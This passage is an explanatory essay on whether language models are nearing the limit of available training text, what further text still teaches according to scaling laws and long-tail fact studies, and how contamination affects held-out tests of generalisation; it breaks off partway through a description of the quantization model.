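# Training language models on nearly all available text: what is left to learn, and how to test generalisation

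## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its answers by making such predictions repeatedly. Developers train these models on text that people have written, and over the years they have used more and more of it. Two claims follow from this. The first is that the easy gains from adding text are running out, because the supply of text is limited and the models have already learned most of what they can from it. The second is that it is getting harder to test whether a model can do something it was not trained on, because the training text leaves out less and less.

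People often make both claims together, but they need different evidence because either could be true without the other. For example, tests could become unreliable while extra text still improved the models.

### How developers train a language model

Most AI companies publish little about how they build their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, traces the main gaps in the evidence on AI development to this lack of public information. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the training data and intermediate versions along with the finished models, which makes the family a good worked example.

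They started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing copies left 9.7 billion. Adding academic papers, computer code, mathematical web pages and an encyclopaedia brought the pool to about 9.3 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and predicts, about 0.8 of an English word. From this pool they mixed a training set of 5.9 trillion tokens, three quarters of it ordinary web pages.

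Pretraining, the first and largest stage, consists of a single exercise. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training algorithm compares the prediction with the token that really came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that the true token would have been a little more probable. If the model gave the true token probability p, its surprise is −ln p, in units called nats. A token at even odds costs 0.69 nats and a token at 1 in 100 costs 4.6. The average over all N tokens is the loss:

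loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token i | the tokens before it)

A lower loss is better. At a loss of 2 nats, a model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens (e² ≈ 7.4). Training specifies no task beyond predicting the next token, so whatever a model learns about chemistry or French, it learns because that knowledge makes the prediction easier.

An epoch is one full pass over a training set. The smaller Olmo 3 model trained for one epoch, and the larger one stopped a little short, at 5.5 trillion tokens. However, the set contains deliberate repeats, with 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages repeated to make up 152 billion tokens of the mix.

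A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given, even if that text is a question. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it further on example answers, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer. They then use reinforcement learning, in which an automatic check or another model scores each answer and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Olmo 3 also had a midtraining stage between pretraining and post-training, which used 100 billion tokens and included maths and code problems, question-and-answer pairs and instructions.

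These later stages are short. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days to train, with about 47 of them spent on pretraining, midtraining and training on long documents. The later stages still matter for testing because they train the model on material that resembles a test. Ettinger and colleagues kept such task data out of pretraining partly because it tends to have an outsized effect on test results.

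### Why the test has to be new

Generalisation is the ability to do well on cases that were not in training. A high score on training material does not show that a program has this ability. *Generalization in Classification*, an online textbook chapter from Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with a program that stores every training question with its answer and looks the answer up when asked. The program gets every stored question right but does no better than guessing on the rest.

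The standard remedy is to split the data, train the model on one part and test it on the other. When research groups share the test part to compare models, they call it a benchmark. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this split as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. It also points out that language models now train on huge, lightly sorted crawls of the web, so the people who run a test no longer know or control what the model saw beforehand. A weaker model may therefore score higher just because its training prepared it better for the test.

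Contamination is the presence of test material, or its equivalent, in training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the reasons for an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results do not reliably reflect how systems perform in real use.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the worry about running short of both text and tests goes like this:

1. Training sets approach the total stock of text that people have published.
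2. Each further token teaches a model less than earlier ones did.
3. Fewer and fewer subjects remain that training has not touched.
4. A good test score therefore no longer shows that a skill extends to new cases.

Diminishing returns and scarcity can each occur without the other. A model that picked up the common patterns early could learn less and less from each page even if the supply were endless, and a small supply could run out while every page was still teaching the model a lot. The problem with tests does not depend on diminishing returns. If training has included text on every subject, it is equally hard to test generalisation whether the last trillion tokens taught the model a great deal or almost nothing.

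The range of subjects a training set covers depends only loosely on its size, and more on which documents it includes. A developer who trained on a random tenth of the web would almost certainly include some pages on every school subject, and so could run out of untouched subjects long before running out of text. A developer could also, in principle, train on every available word except those about organic chemistry, and organic chemistry would still be a fair test of generalisation.

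The conclusion also depends on the rarely stated premise that having read about a subject is enough to explain a good score on new questions about it. A student who reads a physics textbook and then solves a new problem has done more than recall the book. How much more depends on the student, and can't be worked out from how much the student has read.

Saha and Choudhury (2025), in *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy*, cite a projection by Villalobos and colleagues that models will be using all available public text between 2026 and 2032, or earlier. They conclude that keeping tasks and test cases unseen "will become nearly impossible", including newly written and artificially generated tests. Their argument does not rely on diminishing returns. They also address the objection that memorising is good enough if a model does well on the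 tasks people care about. They reply that nobody can list all problems in advance, so nobody knows where a memorising model will fail, and that continuous memorising is impractical because the world keeps changing.

Saha and Choudhury propose testing models on predicting what particular people will do. They gave three models lists of 50 films or pieces of music and asked each model for the ten that a described group of users would pick, with the group defined by things like age, occupation or past choices. GPT-4o did best. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, was only slightly better than random picks on films, and the predictions tended to get worse as the groups got narrower. They argue that a model cannot pass such a test from memory because individual tastes change over time. But the experiment used MovieLens and last.fm, two public collections of ratings and listening records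 that researchers have used for years. Those records are fixed and the models may well have trained on them, so it is not clear that the proposal avoids the problem that motivated it.

### What a held-out test guarantees

Underneath the habit of splitting data there is a theorem. Suppose a model answers n questions, each an independent random draw from some population of questions, and each marked right or wrong. Its true accuracy is the share it would get right over the whole population. Its measured accuracy differs from that only by the luck of the draw, and an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how much luck there can be:

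P(|measured − true| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin that holds with 95% confidence, ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 1,000 questions this is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. If a model gets 80% of them right, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that its true accuracy lies between about 75.7% and 84.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400. Dive into Deep Learning gives roughly 15,000 because its version limits the error in one direction only. The bound is cautious. For 1,000 questions, the usual bell-curve approximation gives a margin of at most 3.1 points.

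The formula does not include the size of the model or its training set, so a thousand fresh questions measure a model trained on six trillion tokens as well as they measure one trained on six thousand.

There are two conditions, and the argument about vanishing tests is really an argument about whether anyone can still meet them.

The test questions must have played no part in producing the model. The theorem in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) requires test items independent of the training set. Training on the questions is the crudest violation of this condition, but using test scores to design new models also violates it. If a team builds T models without looking at any test results and then tests them all on n questions, the chance that at least one score differs from the model's true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2T · exp(−2nε²), according to *Sequential Nature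 of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* (2022). With 1,000 questions, going from one model to 100 widens the margin from 4.3 to 6.4 points, which is tolerable. If the team instead uses each score to design the next model, the bound no longer applies, because the later models depend on the test items. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warned that such reuse easily produces models that fit the quirks of the test set. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), a simple strategy of selectively combining k models can push the error as high as √(k/n), which for 100 models and 1,000 questions would be around 30 points.

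In practice, reusing test sets did less harm than that. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* cites replication studies in which popular benchmarks remained useful after years of heavy reuse. It suggests this is because competing models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracy alone would imply, so testing a hundred of them carries much less risk of overfitting to the test set than testing a hundred independent models. These findings predate models trained on most of the web, and they offer no reassurance about a model whose training data included the test. A published score reveals only a little about the answers, but a model trained on the test may have been trained on all of them if they were included.

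The guarantee also covers only the population that the questions were drawn from. A thousand random questions from French school exams measure how well a model does on French school exams, and the theorem does not cover Portuguese ones. Most benchmarks lack even a clearly defined population. MMLU, a widely used set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, would have a margin of 1.1 points by the formula, but people collected its questions by hand, and it is hard to say what population they randomly sample.

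### Held-out samples and held-out domains

A held-out sample consists of items drawn from the same source as the training data but kept out of training. Such samples do not become scarce as training sets grow. The Olmo 3 mix contains 3.87 billion documents, and setting aside 10,000 at random would remove less than three millionths of them. The fraction would be even smaller if the mix contained every page ever published.

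The developer has to remove copies before setting text aside for testing. Ettinger and colleagues found that 67% of their filtered web documents were redundant exact copies, so a page picked at random would have had an exact copy among the rest at least two times out of three. Reworded copies, or semantic duplicates, are harder to find. Only the developer can do this work, because an outside tester who does not know what went into a model has nothing to set aside.

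A held-out domain is a whole subject or kind of task that is absent from training. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) used the Pile, a collection of 20 kinds of text that include film subtitles, scientific papers, news and comments on computer code. It trained models on 11 kinds, picked at random, then tested them on held-back text from those 11 and on text from the other 9. Only the test on the other 9 shows whether what a model learned carries over to a kind of text it never saw. Even then, the kinds are divided by source, so they can overlap in subject. News and subtitles can both mention football, for example. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, treats carrying over to other kinds of text as a separate research question. Its examples include translation systems that were trained on clean text and then had to translate noisy internet posts.

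Held-out domains become scarce as training sets grow. To hold out a subject, a developer has to find every document on it among billions and then accept a model that lacks that knowledge, so a company that sells the model has little reason to try. Subjects also have no clear boundaries, so removing chemistry textbooks still leaves chemistry in patents and crime novels.

"New cases", in the last step of the argument, can mean two things. If it means fresh examples of a familiar kind, the step fails, at least for developers who control their own data, because they can hold back a sample and Hoeffding's bound applies to it whatever the size of the corpus. If it means cases of an unfamiliar kind, no held-out sample can establish whether the model will handle them, and the worry is serious. People usually mean the second when they ask whether a model could work on a problem that nobody has written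 about yet.

Readers cannot tell from the label "held-out" on a benchmark which of these a developer has tested. Ettinger and colleagues reserved four benchmarks that they did not run on Olmo 3 until its release, and called them held-out. This keeps developers from tuning a model to those tests. But they chose each of the four to match a broad ability that they were targeting in pretraining. One of them, DeepMind Math, tests mathematics, and they had repeated their mathematical web pages more than four times over in training. The larger model's score of 29.6% on it is evidence of how far that training carried over to a test that nobody had tuned for, but not of how the model would do on a subject absent from its training data.

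## How much of the available text models are trained on

The argument about running out begins with the claim that training sets are approaching the total stock of published text. Checking this requires the size of the stock, which researchers have to estimate, and the size of the training sets, which developers only partly disclose. Saha and Choudhury relied on a projection from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects statistics on AI development.

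### The size of the stock

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock by multiplying pages by bytes per page by tokens per byte. Their 2024 revision starts with the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list:

stock in year y = N · B · T · (1 + g)^(y − 2024)

N is the number of pages, which they put at 250 billion (95% interval 100 to 1,200 billion) by estimating the size of Google's index from outside. B is the plain text on an average page, about 7,000 bytes in Common Crawl. T is the number of tokens per byte, about a quarter, and g is the yearly growth, between 0 and 10%.

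For 2024 the growth term is 1, and the central values give 250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4, or about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues varied each input over its range and got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Most of that sixteenfold spread comes from uncertainty in the page count.

Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion tokens by their estimate (100 to 260 trillion). They put the whole web, which includes social media posts and other pages that search engines miss, at 3,100 trillion tokens (1,900 to 5,200 trillion). To get this figure, they estimated that internet users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, scaled that amount by the number of users in other years, and added up the years.

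Much of this text is poor training material. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from published filtering experiments that developers can train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly hurting the model. In one of those experiments, Marion and colleagues (2023) got the best results by keeping about a tenth of the raw text, and adding the rest seemed no better than repeating that tenth. Keeping 10% to 40% of the indexed web leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens.

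Models also learn from training on good text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that repeating a training set can make it as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size. They capped the gain at 5 because reaching 15 would take far more passes than developers normally make. With both adjustments, Epoch AI puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This figure includes the repeats, so the amount of distinct text is considerably smaller.

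Estimates of how much text is available also depend heavily on what researchers believe makes good training text. In 2022 Epoch counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected models to use them up by 2024. It later raised the estimate fivefold because experiments had shown that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than curated collections of books and papers. Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five. Neither change had much to do with how much people had written. A stricter filter would still give a far smaller number. Olmo 3's pool of 9.3 trillion tokens, for example, is less than a tenth of Epoch's figure for Common Crawl alone.

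Paying people to write more would not enlarge the stock of text much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### The forecast and what developers have reported

Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets had grown about 2.4 times a year across some 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 (95% interval roughly 1.9 to 3.0). They averaged this trend with a second projection, based on how much computing power developers are likely to have. Training a model with W weights on D tokens takes about C = 6WD arithmetic operations. Earlier research had found that a fixed budget goes furthest with about 20 tokens per weight, so W = D/20. Substituting that and solving for D gives

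D = √(20C / 6)

In Epoch's median projection, training sets reach the size of the effective stock in 2028, at about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ operations. The 80% interval for that date runs from 2026 to 2032. Developers often use more text than this formula recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3-70B, released in 2024, was trained on about ten times the recommended number of tokens per weight. If the leading models used five times the recommended number, training sets would reach the full stock about a year earlier. With a hundred times the recommended number, Epoch expected developers to be using the full stock by 2025.

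The revision is now two years old and can be compared with what has happened since. Villalobos and colleagues put the largest training sets of 2024 at around 10 trillion tokens, and growth of 2.4 times a year would bring that to 58 trillion in 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller one on 32 trillion. Both figures are below the 35 trillion or so that even the low end of the growth interval would give.

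Other developers report totals in the same range or lower. These figures come from Epoch AI's table of training sets, which covers models up to August 2025, and from the technical reports *Kimi K2* (2025), *GLM-5* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

| Model | Date of release or report | Training tokens (trillions) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 | Epoch AI |
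| Llama 4 (Meta; also trained on images) | April 2025 | 30 | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 15.5 | *Kimi K2* |
| GLM 4.5 (Zhipu) | August 2025 | 23 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | February 2026 | 28.5 | *GLM-5* |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | April 2026 | 25 | *Nemotron 3 Super* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 33 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
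| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June 2026 | 20 | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

Xiaomi's model card for *MiMo V2.5 Pro* gives a training total of 27 trillion tokens. The largest disclosed total grew by a factor of 2.4 in a year, from Llama 3 to Qwen3, exactly as forecast. A year later, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total was slightly below Qwen3's.

A shortage of text could explain the pause, but Nvidia's two models suggest that the amount of computation needed may be the reason. Nvidia trained the larger model on 5 trillion fewer tokens than the smaller one. It probably had more text available than it used, because it built the data mix by adapting the earlier mix and adding new datasets. The larger model activates 55 billion weights for each token, compared with 12 billion in the smaller one, so each token required more than four times as much computation. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) likewise describes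 a first stage that was planned for about 8 trillion tokens but stopped after 6.4 trillion, with a total of about 8.2 trillion over all stages.

The slower growth is still consistent with the forecast, which covers the years up to 2032. If training sets grew 2.4 times a year from 33 trillion tokens in April 2026, they would reach 400 trillion in early 2029. At about 1.5 times a year, the average rate from Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they would reach 400 trillion in the middle of 2032. The median date of 2028 now looks early, at least for developers who publish their totals. Epoch's later estimate of the growth rate, 3.7 times a year, fits the recent record even worse, since at that rate 10 trillion tokens would become 137 trillion in two years.

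Epoch's table has one entry that would change this picture: 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for free download in August 2025. That would be half of the effective stock. But the table includes no explanation for the figure, and it lists only 23 trillion for a smaller OpenAI model released the same day. It would be odd for OpenAI to train two sister models on such different amounts, so the 150 trillion figure is weak evidence.

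The leading closed laboratories don't disclose how many tokens they train on. Epoch's table has no entries for Claude, Gemini or GPT-5. Villalobos and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google did not report dataset sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and infer about 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4 from its estimated computing power. Epoch's table lists 4.9 trillion for the same model. Since estimates for a model from 2023 differ this much, outsiders can't say whether the closed laboratories now train on 30 trillion tokens or 100 trillion.

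### What a token total counts

A disclosed token total differs from the amount of distinct human text, partly because the count depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer, which can merge several words into one token. It estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers it compares.

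Epoch's dataset sizes are supposed to count each data point once, according to Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes them. But Epoch's entry for Kimi K2 is the number of tokens its developers trained it on, rounded to 16 trillion, which includes any repeats.

Other models generated some of the tokens. Web-crawl text is the largest part of Nvidia's mix for Nemotron 3 Ultra, at about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion, and it includes synthetic text as well as pages that people wrote. Nvidia also added separate synthetic questions and answers on law, general knowledge and other subjects. Developers share text too, and about 70% of Motif 3's training text comes from Nvidia's Nemotron collections, so its total is a poor guide to how much text an independent team could collect.

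DeepSeek filtered out automatically generated and templated web pages when it built the V4 corpus. DeepSeek's documentation for the model (2026) describes the pretraining data as public internet text plus datasets licensed from other companies. Neither document divides the 33 trillion tokens into new, repeated and synthetic text, so that figure is an upper limit on how much distinct human writing V4-Pro was trained on.

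### What the stock leaves out

The estimate of 510 trillion tokens leaves out everything that search engines cannot reach. Villalobos and colleagues think that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps such as WhatsApp hold a similar number. They forecast such fast growth in training sets that using all of this text would delay full use of the stock by only about a year and a half. They doubt that anyone will use it all, because training on private messages would be a grave violation of privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits, the average post is worse than the average web page, and the text is split among competing companies. Even the whole-web figure leaves out company records and unscanned books, because it counts only what people put online.

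Site owners have also begun to withdraw text that was once open. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) checked 14,000 web domains that feed popular training sets. Between 2023 and 2024, site owners fully closed off about 5% of the tokens in C4, a collection drawn from Common Crawl, and about 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

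These restrictions affect new crawls more than old ones. Anyone who downloaded the pages earlier still has them, and Common Crawl's archive goes back years. Companies can also pay for access, as DeepSeek does with its licensed data. So the restrictions may take little text away from developers who can afford licences, while widening the gap between them and those who can't.

Text in small languages is already in short supply. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) describes a corpus that grew from 25 billion tokens to 88 billion by early 2025. Most of the growth came from an updated collection from Norway's national library, newspaper articles and transcripts from the public broadcaster. The larger corpus is still under 0.3% of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on. Norwegian is not among the 11 languages in the multilingual part of Nvidia's training mix.

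*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a model built mainly for Tamil, with even less text available. Its developers spent more time assembling the corpus than training the model. They had to convert scanned and badly encoded books into usable text, and finished with 39 billion distinct tokens, which they increased to 50 billion by repetition. They had 8.8 billion tokens of machine-translated Tamil but used only about 1.5 billion, because translated instructions had made an earlier model worse. The training set also included about 1.35 billion tokens of Tamil in Latin letters, the way many people type it. Only about 20 million of those were casual Tamil-English writing by people, and the rest were produced by machines.

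### Where "nearly all" holds

If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens were all distinct human writing from the web, they would make up about 1% of the whole web, 6% of the indexed web and 25% of Common Crawl. By all three measures, the claim that models train on nearly everything people have published is false for the disclosed models.

The claim that models are trained on nearly all available text is harder to dismiss if it is limited to good public text. If 50 to 200 trillion distinct tokens are worth keeping, DeepSeek's 33 trillion is between a sixth and two thirds of them. That range is too narrow, because the size of the web is also uncertain. If the indexed web contains 130 trillion tokens, the bottom of its interval, and a quarter of them are worth keeping, then there are about 33 trillion good tokens and DeepSeek could already have used them all. By Olmo 3's stricter standard, anyone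 training on 30 trillion tokens must already be repeating text, generating it, or accepting pages that Ettinger and colleagues discarded.

Training data probably comes closer to including nearly all text in the case of code, at least the code that programmers publish. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia returned to GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, and collected 173 billion new tokens up to September 2025, less than 1% of the model's training total. The GLM-5 team took new snapshots of the big code-hosting sites and gathered more web pages containing code, which gave them 28% more unique code tokens than before. More than a fifth of the enlarged collection was therefore new, though programmers had written some of it since the earlier collection. These crawls can't collect private company code, which may well be a large share of all code.

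Good mathematical web pages seem even scarcer. Ettinger and colleagues repeated theirs in the Olmo 3 mix, which they would have had little reason to do if they had found more pages of the same quality. But there is more mathematics in books and papers, and the GLM-5 team improved its software for extracting text from both.

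## What additional text still teaches

The largest disclosed models train on about 30 trillion tokens, and the effective stock is about ten times that. The second step of the argument is that each further token teaches a model less than earlier ones did. Whether this is true depends on what a model would learn from the other 270 trillion tokens if a developer could train it on the whole stock.

### The scaling law

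Researchers estimate this with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

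L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. For example, someone who reads "my sister's name is" can only guess the name, however much they have read before. The second term is the extra loss from having only N weights, which shrinks as the model grows. The last term is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text, so it is the only term that more text reduces.

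At 30 trillion tokens the last term is 410.7 / (3 × 10¹³)^0.28, or about 0.069 nats. At 300 trillion it is about 0.036. Ten times the text thus lowers the loss by about 0.033 nats, which would raise the typical probability given to the right token from 50% to about 51.7%. Unlimited text would lower the loss by no more than 0.069 nats.

The true saving is probably smaller. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read the sizes and losses of 240 of the models off a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these constants, the last term falls from 0.025 nats to 0.011, a saving of about 0.014 nats.

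Besiroglu and colleagues found two reasons for the difference. The original paper rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the last term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. With the unrounded exponent, ten times the text saves 0.029 nats. The fitting program had also stopped too early because the original team averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, as one of the lead authors later confirmed.

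The new constants also agree better with other evidence. They imply a best ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio used in Epoch AI's forecast, which matches the other two methods in the original paper. The published constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio stays nearly constant across budgets if a and b are nearly equal. In the new fit they are 0.35 and 0.37. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on C4, and its constants give a saving of 0.015 nats.

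| Growth in training text (tokens) | Saving in nats, constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Saving in nats, constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 300 billion to 3 trillion | 0.119 | 0.075 |
| 3 trillion to 30 trillion | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| 30 trillion to 300 trillion | 0.033 | 0.014 |

Each row adds ten times as many tokens as the row above it and lowers the loss by about half as much, so the average added token lowers the loss by about a twentieth as much. The second step of the argument is therefore correct if the formula holds, but it was equally correct when training sets were a thousandth of their present size. The formula has no point at which the gains suddenly stop, since each tenfold increase in tokens roughly halves the last term.

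All of this extrapolates far beyond the data. The largest runs used to fit the formula had 500 billion tokens, so 30 trillion is 60 times the fitted range and 300 trillion is 600 times. Hoffmann and colleagues warn of significant uncertainty when extrapolating this far. *Skaling* (2026) tested the formula on several collections of training runs. In three of them, its error was roughly twice as large for training sets beyond the fitted range as for those within it, but on the original Chinchilla runs the two errors were equal.

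The formula also assumes that extra text helps small and large models equally. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for models trained with repeated passes over 100 to 400 million tokens, the penalty for having less text grew with model size. If that also holds for single passes over trillions of tokens, the largest models would gain more from additional text than the formula predicts.

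A developer also cannot find out how much is left to learn by subtracting E from a measured loss. The two estimates of E differ by about 0.12 nats, which is more than the last term at 30 trillion tokens. Even Besiroglu and colleagues' standard error for their own estimate, 0.03, is larger than their last term. E also depends on the text, so adding 270 trillion tokens of a different kind would change E itself.

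### What a small average can hide

A saving of 0.014 or 0.033 nats is small next to a loss of about 1.8, but it is an average over every token, and most tokens contribute almost nothing to it. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured the loss of the openly released Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and most of the average loss came from a minority of tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats.

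A large improvement on a few of those hard tokens could lower the average loss as much as a tiny improvement on every token. If a model's probability for the right token rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, its loss on that token falls by 6.2 nats. An improvement of that size on one token in 190 would lower the average loss by 0.033 nats, and on one in 450 by 0.014. One in 190 of 30 trillion tokens is about 160 billion, enough for 16 billion facts mentioned ten times each. This arithmetic shows only that the gains could be concentrated in a few tokens, and extra text could just as well bring many small improvements.

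Xu and colleagues provide a real example with a difference of about the same size. They trained two models with 1.4 billion weights on the same text, but gave one an additional exercise in which some of the input was masked. That model's average loss was 0.03 nats lower, but the differences on individual tokens were sometimes much larger. Its loss was at least one nat lower on 6.6% of tokens and at least one nat higher on 5.4%. Some of those differences must be due to chance, because any two training runs disagree on many tokens.

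The average also gives common facts more weight than rare ones. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) wrote biographies of invented people and divided the people into nine equal groups. The model saw the facts about each person once in the first group, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on up to 256 times. The most frequent group accounts for half of the tokens that state a fact, and the two most frequent for three quarters. If a model forgot everything about the people it saw once or twice, its loss would hardly change.

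Lu and Zhang then trained identical small models in 16-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. On biographies mixed into ordinary web text, the losses differed by about 2%, but the 4-bit model needed 1.52 times as many mentions of a fact to recall it equally well. At the same loss, it still needed about 1.2 times as many. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ in how many rare facts they recall.

### How often a model must read a fact

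The most direct evidence on rare facts in real training text comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. The "long tail" is the many facts that each appear in only a few documents. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence, and checked whether the model's accuracy rose with the count.

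BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 training documents were relevant, and more than 55% when about 10,000 were. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. If ten times as much text contains ten times as many relevant documents, it could add something like ten points on questions about uncommon facts, even if it lowers the loss by only a few hundredths of a nat.

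Kandpal and colleagues also checked whether questions with few relevant documents are simply harder. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the training set. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and hardly at all on those with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong anyway.

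Kandpal and colleagues expected only small gains from a moderate increase in text, such as fivefold, and little from more varied sources, because the sources cover the same things. When they ranked the trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five training collections, the rankings were very similar (correlations of 0.87 to 0.97), so a fact that is rare in one large collection is usually rare in the others. However, the models they tested had trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. A training set of 30 trillion tokens probably mentions many of the same facts a hundred times as often, so some of what was rare in their training data is now common.

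Their counts also overstate how often a model read the fact itself. In a hand-checked sample of 300 documents, one per question, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting invented facts into the training text of models with 360 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these facts rose quickly over the first 300 mentions and levelled off at around 1,000. In Lu and Zhang's mixture of biographies and web text, models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and most of the learning happened between about 10 and 100 mentions. Both experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, and larger models probably need fewer mentions.

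The number of times a fact appears in the training text does not explain everything a model recalls. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that models don't learn facts in isolation, and that other text may hold enough information for an educated guess. For example, a model that knows which names are common in Norway can often guess a person's nationality without having read about that person. Frequency does not determine the order in which a model learns facts either. *LMEnt* (2025) compared saved versions of a model from successive points in training. Between two of them, the model learned some facts that had appeared only one to ten times and forgot others that had appeared more than a thousand times.

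The contexts in which a fact appears also affect how well a model learns it. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) made artificial sequences in which each of 100 facts could appear in up to ten kinds of context. They trained very small models on some combinations of fact and context and tested them on the rest. All the models eventually recalled the facts in the contexts they had trained on, but when each fact had appeared in only one or two kinds of context, some models never learned to recall it in a new one, however long they trained. More variety slowed learning at first but helped later. If natural text works the same way, a new document that mentions a known fact in an unfamiliar context can teach a model something useful even if it contains no new information.

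Some facts are rare even in the full set of existing text. If only three web pages mention a village's first mayor, training once on every page provides only three examples of her. Going from a tenth of the web to all of it helps with facts that people have written down hundreds of times. To provide more examples of rarer facts, a developer would have to repeat the pages or generate new text from them.

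### Skills in order of use

Facts are easy to count, but a model also has to learn skills such as continuing a numbered list or adding two numbers. Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory that covers both and explains why loss falls along such a smooth curve. It makes three assumptions:

1. What a model learns comes in separate pieces, each a fact or skill that the model either has or lacks.
2. Models learn the pieces in order of how much they reduce the loss, which in the simplest version means in order of how often they are useful.
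3. The frequencies follow a power law, with the k-th most useful piece coming into play on a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), for some positive number α.

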